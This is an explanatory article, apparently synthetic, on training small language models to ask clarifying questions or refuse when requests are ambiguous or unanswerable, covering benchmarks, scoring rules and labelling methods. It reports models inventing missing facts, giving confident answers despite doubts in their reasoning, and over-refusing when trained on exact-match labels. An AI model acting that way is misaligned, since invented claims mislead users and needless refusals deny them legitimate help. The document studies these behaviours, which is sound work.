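# Training a small language model to refuse when a request is ambiguous and not to speculate: methods, evidence and limits

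## What is being trained, and how small models behave without it

Language models tend to answer whatever a user asks, including questions with several reasonable readings and questions that nobody could settle from the information at hand. Developers can fine-tune a model to decline or ask for the missing detail in those cases, and to assert nothing it cannot support. This training is a behavioural specialisation. It changes how a model responds to certain inputs and does not aim to add knowledge or general ability. Small models are natural candidates because they cost less to train and hold fewer facts than large ones.

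*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for prednisone at 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. If the owner had said that the dog weighs 10 kilograms, "50 milligrams" would be correct. Without the weight, that answer is speculation, a claim stated as fact that neither the message nor the model's reliable knowledge supports. "I can't work out a dose from this" is a refusal, and "How much does she weigh?" is a clarifying question. Both are abstentions because they withhold a definite answer, though the question is more helpful to the owner. A reply such as "5 milligrams for each kilogram she weighs" is a borderline case. Kirichenko and colleagues would probably count it as an abstention, since their definition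 includes partial answers.

The dosing question is an unanswerable request, meaning that it is clear but the available information is not enough to answer it. An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable reading, each calling for a different answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of someone asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, a title shared by more than one film. The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. The model answered 1940, and in its reasoning it credited the bill to Senator Robert Dole, who was a teenager at the time. When the researchers added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations and repeated the question, it asked which bill the user meant. One example proves little, but it suggests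 that the model could already ask a clarifying question and by default did not.

Before Itai and colleagues intervened, Qwen3-4B abstained on every harmful request in their test set, but it abstained less often on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional entities. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may therefore still make up an answer to an ambiguous one.

### Small models and the reasons for using them

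A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one, appends it and repeats. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. There is no agreed boundary between small and large models. KDnuggets' *Best Small Language Models on Hugging Face Right Now!* defines small models as those with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which can run on one consumer graphics card, a laptop or a recent phone. A limit of about 8 billion would also include the Llama and Qwen models of that size, which appear throughout the research on abstention.

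People deploy small models to save money, since fewer parameters mean less computation per token, and to keep data private, since the text can stay on the device. A model on a phone also works without a connection. *On-Device AI Leaderboard 2026* (2026), published by the phone app vendor Cove, lists Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B as each taking 1.5 gigabytes of storage and needing at least 4 gigabytes of memory.

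Developers publish the weights of many small models, so anyone can fine-tune them. Among current models, LLM Reference's *Best Small Language Models Under 10B Parameters (2026)* ranks Qwen3.5-9B first (though it is slightly over the limit), IBM's Granite 4.2 8B second and Gemma 4 E4B fifth. Mistral AI's Ministral 3 comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and, according to *Recipe for Smaller, Capable Models*, in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning variants. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) adds Nanbeige 4.1 3B and Cohere's Tiny Aya, both released in early 2026. The scores that LLM Reference lists for its top picks come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in which every question has a right answer, so they don't measure how a model handles a question that has none. Research on abstention also lags behind model releases, and the experiments below used older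 models, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 generations.

### How training changes a response

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example inputs paired with desired outputs. In the dosing case, the owner's message would be paired with "How much does she weigh?". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the desired output more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(token) over that output. Because this rewards only similarity to the examples, a training set that contained only abstentions would push the model towards abstaining on everything, including the message that does state the dog's weight.

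Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed for training. Updating every weight requires memory for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, which is added to W. In Qwen3-4B, which uses internal vectors of 2,560 numbers, a square matrix of that width has about 6.55 million entries. A rank-16 correction to it needs one matrix of 2,560 by 16 and one of 16 by 2,560, for a total of 81,920 entries, or 1.25% as many. The trainer can keep the adapter as a separate file and detach it later. Since LoRA only determines which numbers change, it works with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

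Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, with one marked as better. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model so that the new model does not drift far. For a question about a dose, the trainer could prefer "How much does she weigh?" and reject "50 milligrams". The rejected response shows the model a speculative answer to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning on the clarifying question alone does not.

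In reinforcement learning, the model generates several outputs for an input, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely, so no one has to write example answers. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic check supplies the score, for example by comparing a final number with a known solution. If the check rewards only correct answers, a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

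These methods all shift the probabilities from which a model draws its output, rather than installing a rule. The sampling temperature T changes the draw by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a model's reply to the dosing question begins with either a clarifying question, at probability 0.8, or a dose, at 0.2. At temperature 1, it gives a dose 20% of the time. This falls to about 15% at temperature 0.8 and about 6% at 0.5, and at zero the model always begins with the clarifying question. A single test run at a temperature above zero therefore cannot show what the model will do on the next run.

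Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. For example, a model trained on dosing questions that omit the patient's weight may be given a tax question that omits the year, or the same dosing question in a long, badly spelled message.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues have made the broadest measurement so far of how models without special training in abstention behave. They shortlisted 82 datasets from the research literature and kept 17 in which at least some questions call for abstention. They made three more from standard math and science tests by taking problems that give background before the final question and adding a copy of each with the background deleted. The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones.

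The questions fall into six kinds. Some have no known answer because they concern the future or an unsolved problem. Some start from a false premise, such as the existence of leopards with wings, and others ask for a personal view as though it were a fact. Stale questions have answers that changed after the model's training data ended. Questions with an underspecified context give background that lacks a necessary fact, as in the dosing case. Questions with an underspecified intent leave open what the user means, for instance by omitting the country.

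Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them at a temperature of 0.8, and used another language model to judge whether each response abstained. The judge matched human labels on 88% of a hand-checked sample. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average recall, 0.71, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.69. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 0.66, so it answered about a third of the questions it should have abstained on. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted, was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models erred mainly by answering when they should have abstained.

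These averages cover wide differences. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of stale questions, 82% of questions with an underspecified intent, 69% with an underspecified context and 53% with a false premise. Its scores varied about as much within a single kind of situation. When the background was deleted from the questions, it scored 0.91 on school arithmetic and 0.53 on graduate science. Across models, recall fell to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the patient's details, which is uncomfortably close to the dosing case.

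Size made almost no difference within the Llama 3.1 Instruct family, which scored 0.66 at 8 billion parameters, 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion. This is encouraging for anyone starting with a small model, but it does not hold for every training recipe. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series built on Llama 3.1, and its finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.51, compared with 0.66 for the 70-billion one.

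| Tülu 3 stage | Correct refusal rate, 8B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 8B | Correct refusal rate, 70B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

At 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23 points and left the average correct refusal rate unchanged, but recall on underspecified contexts dropped sharply. Kirichenko and colleagues tentatively attribute this drop to a shortage of such prompts in the training data. Preference optimisation then raised the average correct refusal rate. RLVR lowered it again by two points at 8 billion parameters and one at 70 billion, a smaller loss than the paper's description of it as a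 surprising degradation suggests. Some of the gains may also reflect familiarity with the material, because Tülu's training data include the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset that supplies part of the benchmark.

Meta's instruction tuning of the same 8-billion-parameter base model reached 0.66, 15 points above Tülu's, with somewhat lower accuracy. Since both models started from the same weights, training after pretraining evidently has a large influence on abstention.

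Abstention fell most after training for long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B averaged 0.46, against 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on, and s1.1 32B averaged 0.43, against 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B. The average fall of 24% given in the abstract is in percentage points; the relative falls in correct abstentions were 30% and 39%. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes most. The models often invented the missing background, and many expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse. The size of the loss at 4 or 8 billion parameters remains uncertain, because both models are several times larger and OpenAI's o1 showed no steady trend with reasoning effort. The results are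 still a reason for care in choosing a reasoning variant as the starting point.

Prompting is a simpler alternative to fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but fine-tuning is worth the effort only if it works better than such a prompt.

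### Results on newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a later small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on a sample of 8,220 questions from the benchmark, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The model's average F1 score for abstention, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.590. A model that abstained on every question in the pooled sample would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.447 and an F1 of about 0.62. The comparison is rough, because the paper averaged scores over datasets with different mixes of questions, but it shows that this newer small model had not solved the problem of when to abstain.

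*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested only how models respond when they lack knowledge. Jung and Gonen spliced parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those with no match in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. Because a model cannot know anything about these terms, they counted every response other than an abstention as a hallucination. Across six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average hallucination rate was 16.2% when the prompt asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when it asked what the thing meant. The second question presupposes that the thing exists, and the models tended to accept that premise.

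Model family mattered more here than size. Across the whole benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of prompts and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. Within the Qwen 3 family, the rate for questions about the meaning of an invented term fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.9% at 4 billion, stayed near that level up to 14 billion, and rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, it rose from 26.4% at 8 billion to 50.9% at 70 billion. Fine-tuning for a profession could raise or lower the rate. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B lowered it from 90.1% to 47.2%, while a legal version of Mistral 7B raised it from 63.8% to 89.7%. Adapting a small model to a subject may therefore unintentionally change how often it abstains.

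The models that abstained most on PhantomBench's invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real terms, so their low rates on the benchmark partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Abstentions can also contain speculation. When Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand, they found that 11 contained a false or invented claim about something related. A model can therefore decline a question and still mislead the user, so counting refusals is no substitute for checking what they contain.

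### Trained behaviour and reliability

The case for specialised training depends partly on showing that it can teach a model to refuse when it should. To test this, researchers give the model new requests of the kind it practised on, both before and after training. They count the unanswerable requests it now catches and the answerable ones it now refuses. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, compares versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct trained this way with the original model.

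The other claim is that people can then rely on the trained model, but this depends as much on how the model is prompted as on its average score. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to abstain on mathematics problems, with a sentence in each prompt that set the degree of caution. Changing only that sentence lowered the model's average F1 on their AbstentionBench sample from 0.677 with the most cautious version to 0.472 with a bolder one. The instruction-tuned model without this training averaged 0.590. They detected the trained model's abstentions by exact match and used a judge for the other model, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable.

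Suppose that, after training, a small model asks for the weight in response to 97 of 100 new dosing questions that omit it. That is good evidence that the training worked for dosing questions. But a veterinary service that received a thousand such questions a day could still expect to send out about 30 invented doses daily. The test also would not have covered questions that give the weight without saying whether it is in pounds or kilograms.

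## Deciding which requests to answer, query or refuse

Suppose the dog's owner adds that the dog weighs 22 but leaves out the unit. At 5 milligrams per kilogram, the dose is 110 milligrams if the dog weighs 22 kilograms and about 50 if it weighs 22 pounds. One person labelling training examples might write a clarifying question as the desired output, while another might assume pounds because the owner is American and write "50 milligrams". Training on both examples would teach the model contradictory behaviour, so before collecting any data a developer needs a written specification that two labellers would apply in the same way.

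It is hard to decide which requests are ambiguous. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) left AmbigNQ, a crowdsourced set of ambiguous questions, out of their main dataset because its annotators had been inconsistent about how vague a question must be to count as underspecified. The annotators were told to list every plausible answer using Wikipedia, and a diligent search can turn up a second reading for many questions. The question in the paper's title, a real one from a standard test set, doesn't specify the championship, the date or what "richest" means.

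Models also make mistakes when they classify questions as underspecified. Of the ten that Huang and colleagues tested, the best, Qwen3-4B, agreed with the existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, about half of them underspecified, and on 77% of a smaller set that a linguist had checked. It flagged as underspecified a question about the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. Its stated reason was that the cause of death of "Franz Liszt Sr." is contested. Liszt's father was Adam Liszt, and in any case doubt about a historical fact does not give a question two meanings.

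### Kinds of case

Most of the cases a specification has to cover appear in CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues introduced in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI's post *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) describes its five classes: incomplete requests, unsupported requests, indeterminate requests, requests that treat the model as a human, and unsafe requests. The researchers took some requests from older datasets, generated others with GPT models, and had people verify the evaluation portion. They also added harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline, such as how to break into the car detailing business.

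CoCoNot's example of unclear intent is "Ok Google, what's the capital?", which names no country, so the natural response is to ask which one. *Abstain-R1* illustrates missing context with a maths problem in which a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan x) = x and the user wants x² + y but doesn't define y. Since x² is about 0.618, the model could ask for y or reply "0.618 + y", and a labeller needs to know which to write.

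When a question rests on a false premise, the model should correct it. Llama 2 7B answered a question about when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* without doing so. A bare refusal would have left the user's mistake uncorrected, and a clarifying question would have made little sense. If a question has no known answer, such as who will win the World Cup in 2050, nobody can supply the missing information, so the model should refuse and explain why.

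Whether a model's knowledge is outdated depends on the model and the date. A model with a search tool can easily answer a question about Japan's current prime minister, which a model whose training data ended two years ago may get wrong. Ai2 accepts a partial answer to such questions if the model acknowledges its limits. On matters of opinion, Ai2 wants the model to point out that no single answer is correct, and criticises GPT-4 for naming the Wright brothers' first flight as the most iconic moment in aviation history. Many users would be happy with that reply, so labellers will probably need more worked examples for opinions than for anything else.

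Later taxonomies classify these requests differently. Kirichenko and colleagues have no class for unsafe requests and separate missing context from unclear intent. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts cases by whether the problem is in the request, in the model's knowledge or in a conflict with human values. Huang and colleagues classify only underspecified questions. Some lack a component, like the question about the capital, and some contain an unclear reference, such as "the Giants", which could mean a football or a baseball team. Others leave open the perspective (did the First World War "break out" politically or militarily?) or the standard, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

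CoCoNot is still the most useful starting point for a specification because it defines acceptable responses for each class of request. These definitions are too loose to serve as training targets, though, because two labellers could both follow them and write quite different outputs. For an underspecified request, CoCoNot allows either a clarifying question or an answer that covers several possibilities. For an indeterminate request, it allows a refusal, an approximate answer or a summary of views.

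Ai2 found that models directly answered incomplete and unsupported requests most often. Even models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did so as much as 30% of the time in some cases. A system prompt describing what to decline had mixed effects on these requests, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues later got better results from prompting.

### Ambiguous and unanswerable requests

A labeller can tell an ambiguous request from an unanswerable one by writing out each reading as a complete question. If a message gives a dog's weight only as "22", the labeller can write "How much for a dog of 22 kilograms?" and "How much for a dog of 22 pounds?" Both questions have answers, so the message is ambiguous. "How much for my dog?" has only one reading, and it is unanswerable because rephrasing it doesn't supply the missing weight.

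Anyone relying on published results should distinguish ambiguous requests from unanswerable ones, because much of the training evidence concerns only the latter. *Abstain-R1* excludes semantic ambiguity by definition, and leaves out datasets built around deliberately vague wording. It covers clear questions that lack a condition, contain a false premise or contradiction, or concern something unknown. A model trained to detect an undefined variable may still not detect that "the Giants" could be two teams, because an undefined variable tends to block the calculation, while every reading of an ambiguous question leads to a fluent and complete answer. Detecting ambiguity may not be enough either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models detect ambiguity but rarely produce a clarifying question, so a label should specify the response as well as the kind of request.

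A request's ambiguity can also depend on the model. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number that a given model can produce. To estimate model ambiguity, they repeatedly prompt the model for all plausible answers and have it write a more specific question for each. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives that answer again when asked the more specific question. Larger models generally knew more of the valid answers.

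This matters for small models because, if annotators who know both films write the labels, a model with information about only one will learn to generate clarifying questions about a distinction it cannot use. But the answer "Scarlett Johansson" is still wrong for someone who meant the 1967 film. Labelling by world ambiguity seems the safer default where errors have serious consequences, and developers can then use the method of Tang and colleagues to identify which clarifying questions the model could follow up.

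They also set conditions that a labeller can use to judge whether a clarification is valid. The clarified question must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Clarifications that lead to the same answer count as one, so there is no reason to ask about a difference in meaning that doesn't change the answer.

### When answering pays

Some requests are clear, but the model has only a fair chance of answering them correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a scoring rule for this situation. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

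p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 3.

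*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the multiplied-out form, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

Ordinary accuracy scoring corresponds to t = 0 and so favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

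To choose the threshold t, a developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. A penalty of L gives t = L/(1 + L), so if a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, t is 0.95. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, so one threshold will not suit every use.

The rule creates an incentive, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, it does not ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Stating the threshold in the prompt may have little effect on small models. Moon gave 12 open checkpoints of 3 to 8 billion parameters the option to reply "I abstain", and raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their average abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The developer should therefore use the threshold to decide the labels and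 not rely on the model to apply it.

### Asking, refusing or stating an assumption

The scoring rule can also cover ambiguous requests if it deducts points for the time a clarifying question takes the user. Suppose that a request has two readings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, that the model can answer either one correctly, and that t is again 0.75. Answering the likelier reading has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and refusing scores 0. If the deduction for a question is 0.1 and the user's reply settles the reading, the model then answers correctly and scores 0.9 in total.

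With these values, asking is better than answering unless the likelier reading has a probability above 97.5%. The model would therefore ask very often, and a penalty of 0.1 for asking is probably too low for the third question in a row. With a penalty of 0.4, the model should answer directly once the probability of the likelier reading passes 90%.

The score of 0.9 also assumes that the model will answer correctly once the user has clarified the question. Huang and colleagues had one model rewrite underspecified questions to be specific and another answer them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o's word-overlap score rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. This is an upper bound because the rewriting model had seen the correct answers. Clarification evidently helps, but the model can still often be wrong. If it would be right only 70% of the time after the user's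 reply, it would score −0.2 on average for answering and lose another 0.1 for asking. The total of −0.3 is worse than refusing at once. In this example, a question is worth asking only if the reply would raise the model's chance of being right above 77.5%.

Asking a clarifying question also helps only if someone is there to reply. In an overnight batch pipeline, nobody will, so asking scores −0.1, the penalty for a question, and refusing is better. If a user may or may not return, asking beats refusing only when the chance of a reply is above 10%.

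Even then, a serious alternative to refusing is to answer under a stated assumption, for example "Taking 22 as pounds, about 50 milligrams". *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research tasks, treats this as distinct from both asking and failing to notice that anything is missing. The objection to training refusals is that a user often gets more from such an answer than from none. Whether this is true depends on how much harm a wrong assumption does when the user can see it. If the user spots the mistake and loses only a little time, the penalty might be 0.3 instead of 3, and the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61.

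| Response to the two-reading request | Someone can reply | Nobody can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the likelier reading without comment | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ask which reading the user meant | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Answer the likelier reading under a stated assumption | 0.61 | 0.61 if someone later reads the assumption, −0.2 if not |

The objection depends on the penalty of 0.3, which is a guess. A penalty that low is plausible for a draft email or a chart that the user will look over, but not for a dose, because a worried owner may skip to the number, or for a pipeline that extracts the number and discards the sentence around it. The objection also holds only if one reading is fairly likely. A missing weight could take dozens of values, and an assumption that is right one time in ten scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.17 even at the lower penalty. The objection is therefore strongest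 for ambiguous requests where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and much weaker for unanswerable requests.

When a request has two or three possible readings, the model can answer each one: "50 milligrams if you mean pounds, 110 if you mean kilograms." The user doesn't have to reply, and the model doesn't have to assume a reading. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to count such a response as proper abstention on an ambiguous question if the model acknowledges the ambiguity. A small model can do this only if it knows every answer, and the user still has to pick the right one.

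### What counts as speculation

A specification also has to govern the claims within a response. Suppose a shop's notice lists a closing time of six for Monday and Tuesday, and a user asks about Wednesday. "Probably six, since it closes then on Monday and Tuesday" is a labelled inference, because it marks the conclusion as uncertain and gives the grounds. "Probably around six" is a hedged guess, because it expresses doubt but gives no grounds. "It closes at six" is an unsupported assertion and, strictly speaking, the only speculation of the three, because it alone states the claim as fact.

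A model trained only against unsupported assertions may learn to put "probably" in front of claims it has made up. It seems safer to prohibit hedged guesses as well and to allow inferences whose premises the reader can see. Wen and colleagues would class a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, and labellers need a rule for such replies.

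Labellers could also reasonably disagree about an answer such as "She's a beagle, so about 10 kilograms, which makes 50 milligrams." The answer states its premises, and 10 kilograms is a fair estimate for beagles in general, but the owner never gave this dog's weight. One labeller might accept the weight as a labelled inference and another might reject it as an invented fact. A workable rule is to allow general knowledge as a premise only when an ordinary exception would do no harm. Labellers would then reject the estimate for a dose but accept it if the owner wanted to know what size of bed to buy.

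A paraphrase can also go beyond its source. If a supplied article reports that patients who took a drug recovered faster, "the drug speeds recovery" adds a causal claim. For each claim, the labeller should be able to point to a supporting passage, evidence that the model reliably knows the fact, or premises stated in the same response. This applies even to claims attached to a refusal, as in "I can't find Wednesday's hours, but shops here usually close early midweek."

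### Putting the decisions in order

Labellers are more likely to agree if they make these decisions in a fixed order. For the dosing service, the instructions might run as follows:

1. Read only what the model will receive, including any documents and the date, and note whether anyone can reply.
2. Write out the readings that an ordinary user might have meant. Merge those that have the same answer.
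3. If several remain, ask which one the user meant. If nobody can reply, answer each reading when there are at most three and the model knows the answers, and otherwise refuse.
4. If one remains, check it for a false premise and correct any you find.
5. Answer if the supplied material or the model's tested knowledge puts the chance of being right above t.
6. If it does not, ask for the missing fact when the user is likely to have it and can reply. Otherwise refuse, and name what is missing.

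A service that drafts emails would add a step that allows the model to make assumptions if it states them. Every specification should also define the form of an abstention, because models don't always declare one. Moon collected replies to prompts that included a scoring rule but no set wording for abstaining. Of these replies, 12.7% declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% withheld an answer without doing so.

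Two people can then label the same hundred requests separately and compare results. Raw agreement is misleading when most requests are answerable. If both labellers mark 90% of requests "answer" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 91% agreement gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Each disagreement should go into the specification as a worked example with a ruling, and the labellers should then label a hundred new requests. Requests on which they still disagree are poor training examples because they have no settled answer for the model to learn.

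## Building the examples and running supervised fine-tuning

Some labels depend on which questions the model can answer, so labellers cannot supply them all, even if they agree on every request. A labeller can see that a message omits the dog's weight, but not whether a particular 4-billion-parameter model can correctly name a film's director. Developers therefore test the model on factual questions before labelling them. To create examples of other refusals, they remove a fact that the answer needs, change one detail of a clear request, or invent something that nobody could know about.

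### Labelling by the model's own knowledge

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic procedure in *R-Tuning*. They ran a model once over questions with known answers, then put the questions it got right into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, they trained the model to give the correct answer to every question and then, when asked whether it was sure, to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" according to the set. They also tried replacing the uncertain answers altogether. Later researchers often replace them with "I don't know", so results published under the name R-Tuning can come from models trained on different targets.

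After this training, OpenLLaMA 3B refused 87% of questions with false premises and 91% of the unanswerable questions in a test set called SelfAware. After conventional fine-tuning, it refused 2% and 5%, even with a prompt that allowed refusals. These rates count only questions the model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on both.

Keeping the correct answer in an uncertain example trains the model to state something it did not know. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can encourage hallucination, and other researchers have since filtered such facts out of the training data or given them less weight. But filtering can reduce accuracy. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B answered 17.2% of a set of medical questions correctly when trained only on facts it already knew, compared with 20.4% when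 trained on everything. The filtered version did slightly better on science questions.

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, since the model can guess correctly or slip on something it usually gets right. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each open-ended question at a temperature of 1 and calculates the share that are correct. If that share is below a chosen cut-off, the question is labelled "I don't know". Otherwise, it keeps its answer.

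### Ten answers and a cut-off

Suppose a developer samples ten answers per question and keeps the answer if at least five are correct. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time will fall below this cut-off about once in 7,000 tries, whereas a single sample would mislabel it one time in ten.

A cut-off of five correct answers in ten samples works badly for a question that the model gets right half the time. The question will keep its answer 62% of the time and become a refusal 38% of the time. Two such questions have a 47% chance of being treated differently, purely by luck. Taking more samples would make the labels more reliable for questions whose true rate is 40% or 60%, but not for those exactly at the cut-off.

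The developer should set the cut-off according to how serious an error would be. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the developer would require at least eight correct answers out of ten, and every question with four to six correct would become a refusal. The labels would then be arbitrary for questions where the model's true rate of correct answers is around 75%.

Developers can also drop or reweight questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version of R-Tuning that keeps a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps every answer but weights each example in the loss by (Sk + 1)/(S + 1), where S is the number of samples and k is the share that are correct. It adds a special "don't know" token after the answer only when no sample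 was correct. The paper used five samples, and the table applies the formula to ten.

| Correct answers out of ten | Cut-off at five | Unanimous results only | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Answer followed by a "don't know" token, weight 0.09 |
| 4 | "I don't know" | Discard | Answer, weight 0.45 |
| 5 | Answer | Discard | Answer, weight 0.55 |
| 6 | Answer | Discard | Answer, weight 0.64 |
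| 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer, weight 1 |

Discarding questions with mixed results slightly raised Qwen3-8B's score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 75.0 to 76.2. The score combines how well the model answers questions it can answer and how well it refuses those it can't. The drawback is that the model never trains on borderline questions.

The middle group can contain ambiguous questions, so it is worth reading some of it before discarding it. Suppose a model is asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* and answers Sterling Holloway five times and Scarlett Johansson five times. If the answer key lists only Holloway, the question scores five out of ten, even though the model may know both film versions. The right label is a clarifying question, which sampling for correctness alone will never produce.

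The method of marking answers also affects which questions the model is trained to refuse. On questions supplied with a background paragraph, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* found that exact matching agreed with a human marker 63% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 93% of the time. Exact matching marked no answers correct for 40% of the science questions, compared with 14% for the judge. If the key has "Scarlett Johansson" and the model writes "Johansson", exact matching marks the answer wrong, and the model is trained to refuse a question it answered correctly. Zhu and colleagues used exact matching for their open questions, which may explain some of the excessive refusal they were trying to reduce.

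Zhang and colleagues also labelled questions without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked as uncertain the half of the questions whose answers varied most. This method usually ranked answers by confidence better than their original one, but it can label a question as certain when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Removing the evidence an answer needs

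When the model answers from a supplied document, its memory matters less than the text in front of it. A developer can then create an unanswerable request by removing the fact that settles it. Kirichenko and colleagues did this to build parts of their benchmark, and the same method can produce training examples:

1. Take a passage, a question it answers and the sentence that contains the answer.
2. Delete that sentence, or substitute a passage on the same subject that leaves the fact out.
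3. Search the remaining text for another route to the answer. A vet's note may omit the dog's weight but still mention a 50-milligram tablet.
4. Have a person or a stronger model try to answer from what remains, and discard the example if they succeed.
5. Write a refusal that names the missing fact, or a question if the user could supply it.
6. Keep the original passage and answer as a second example.

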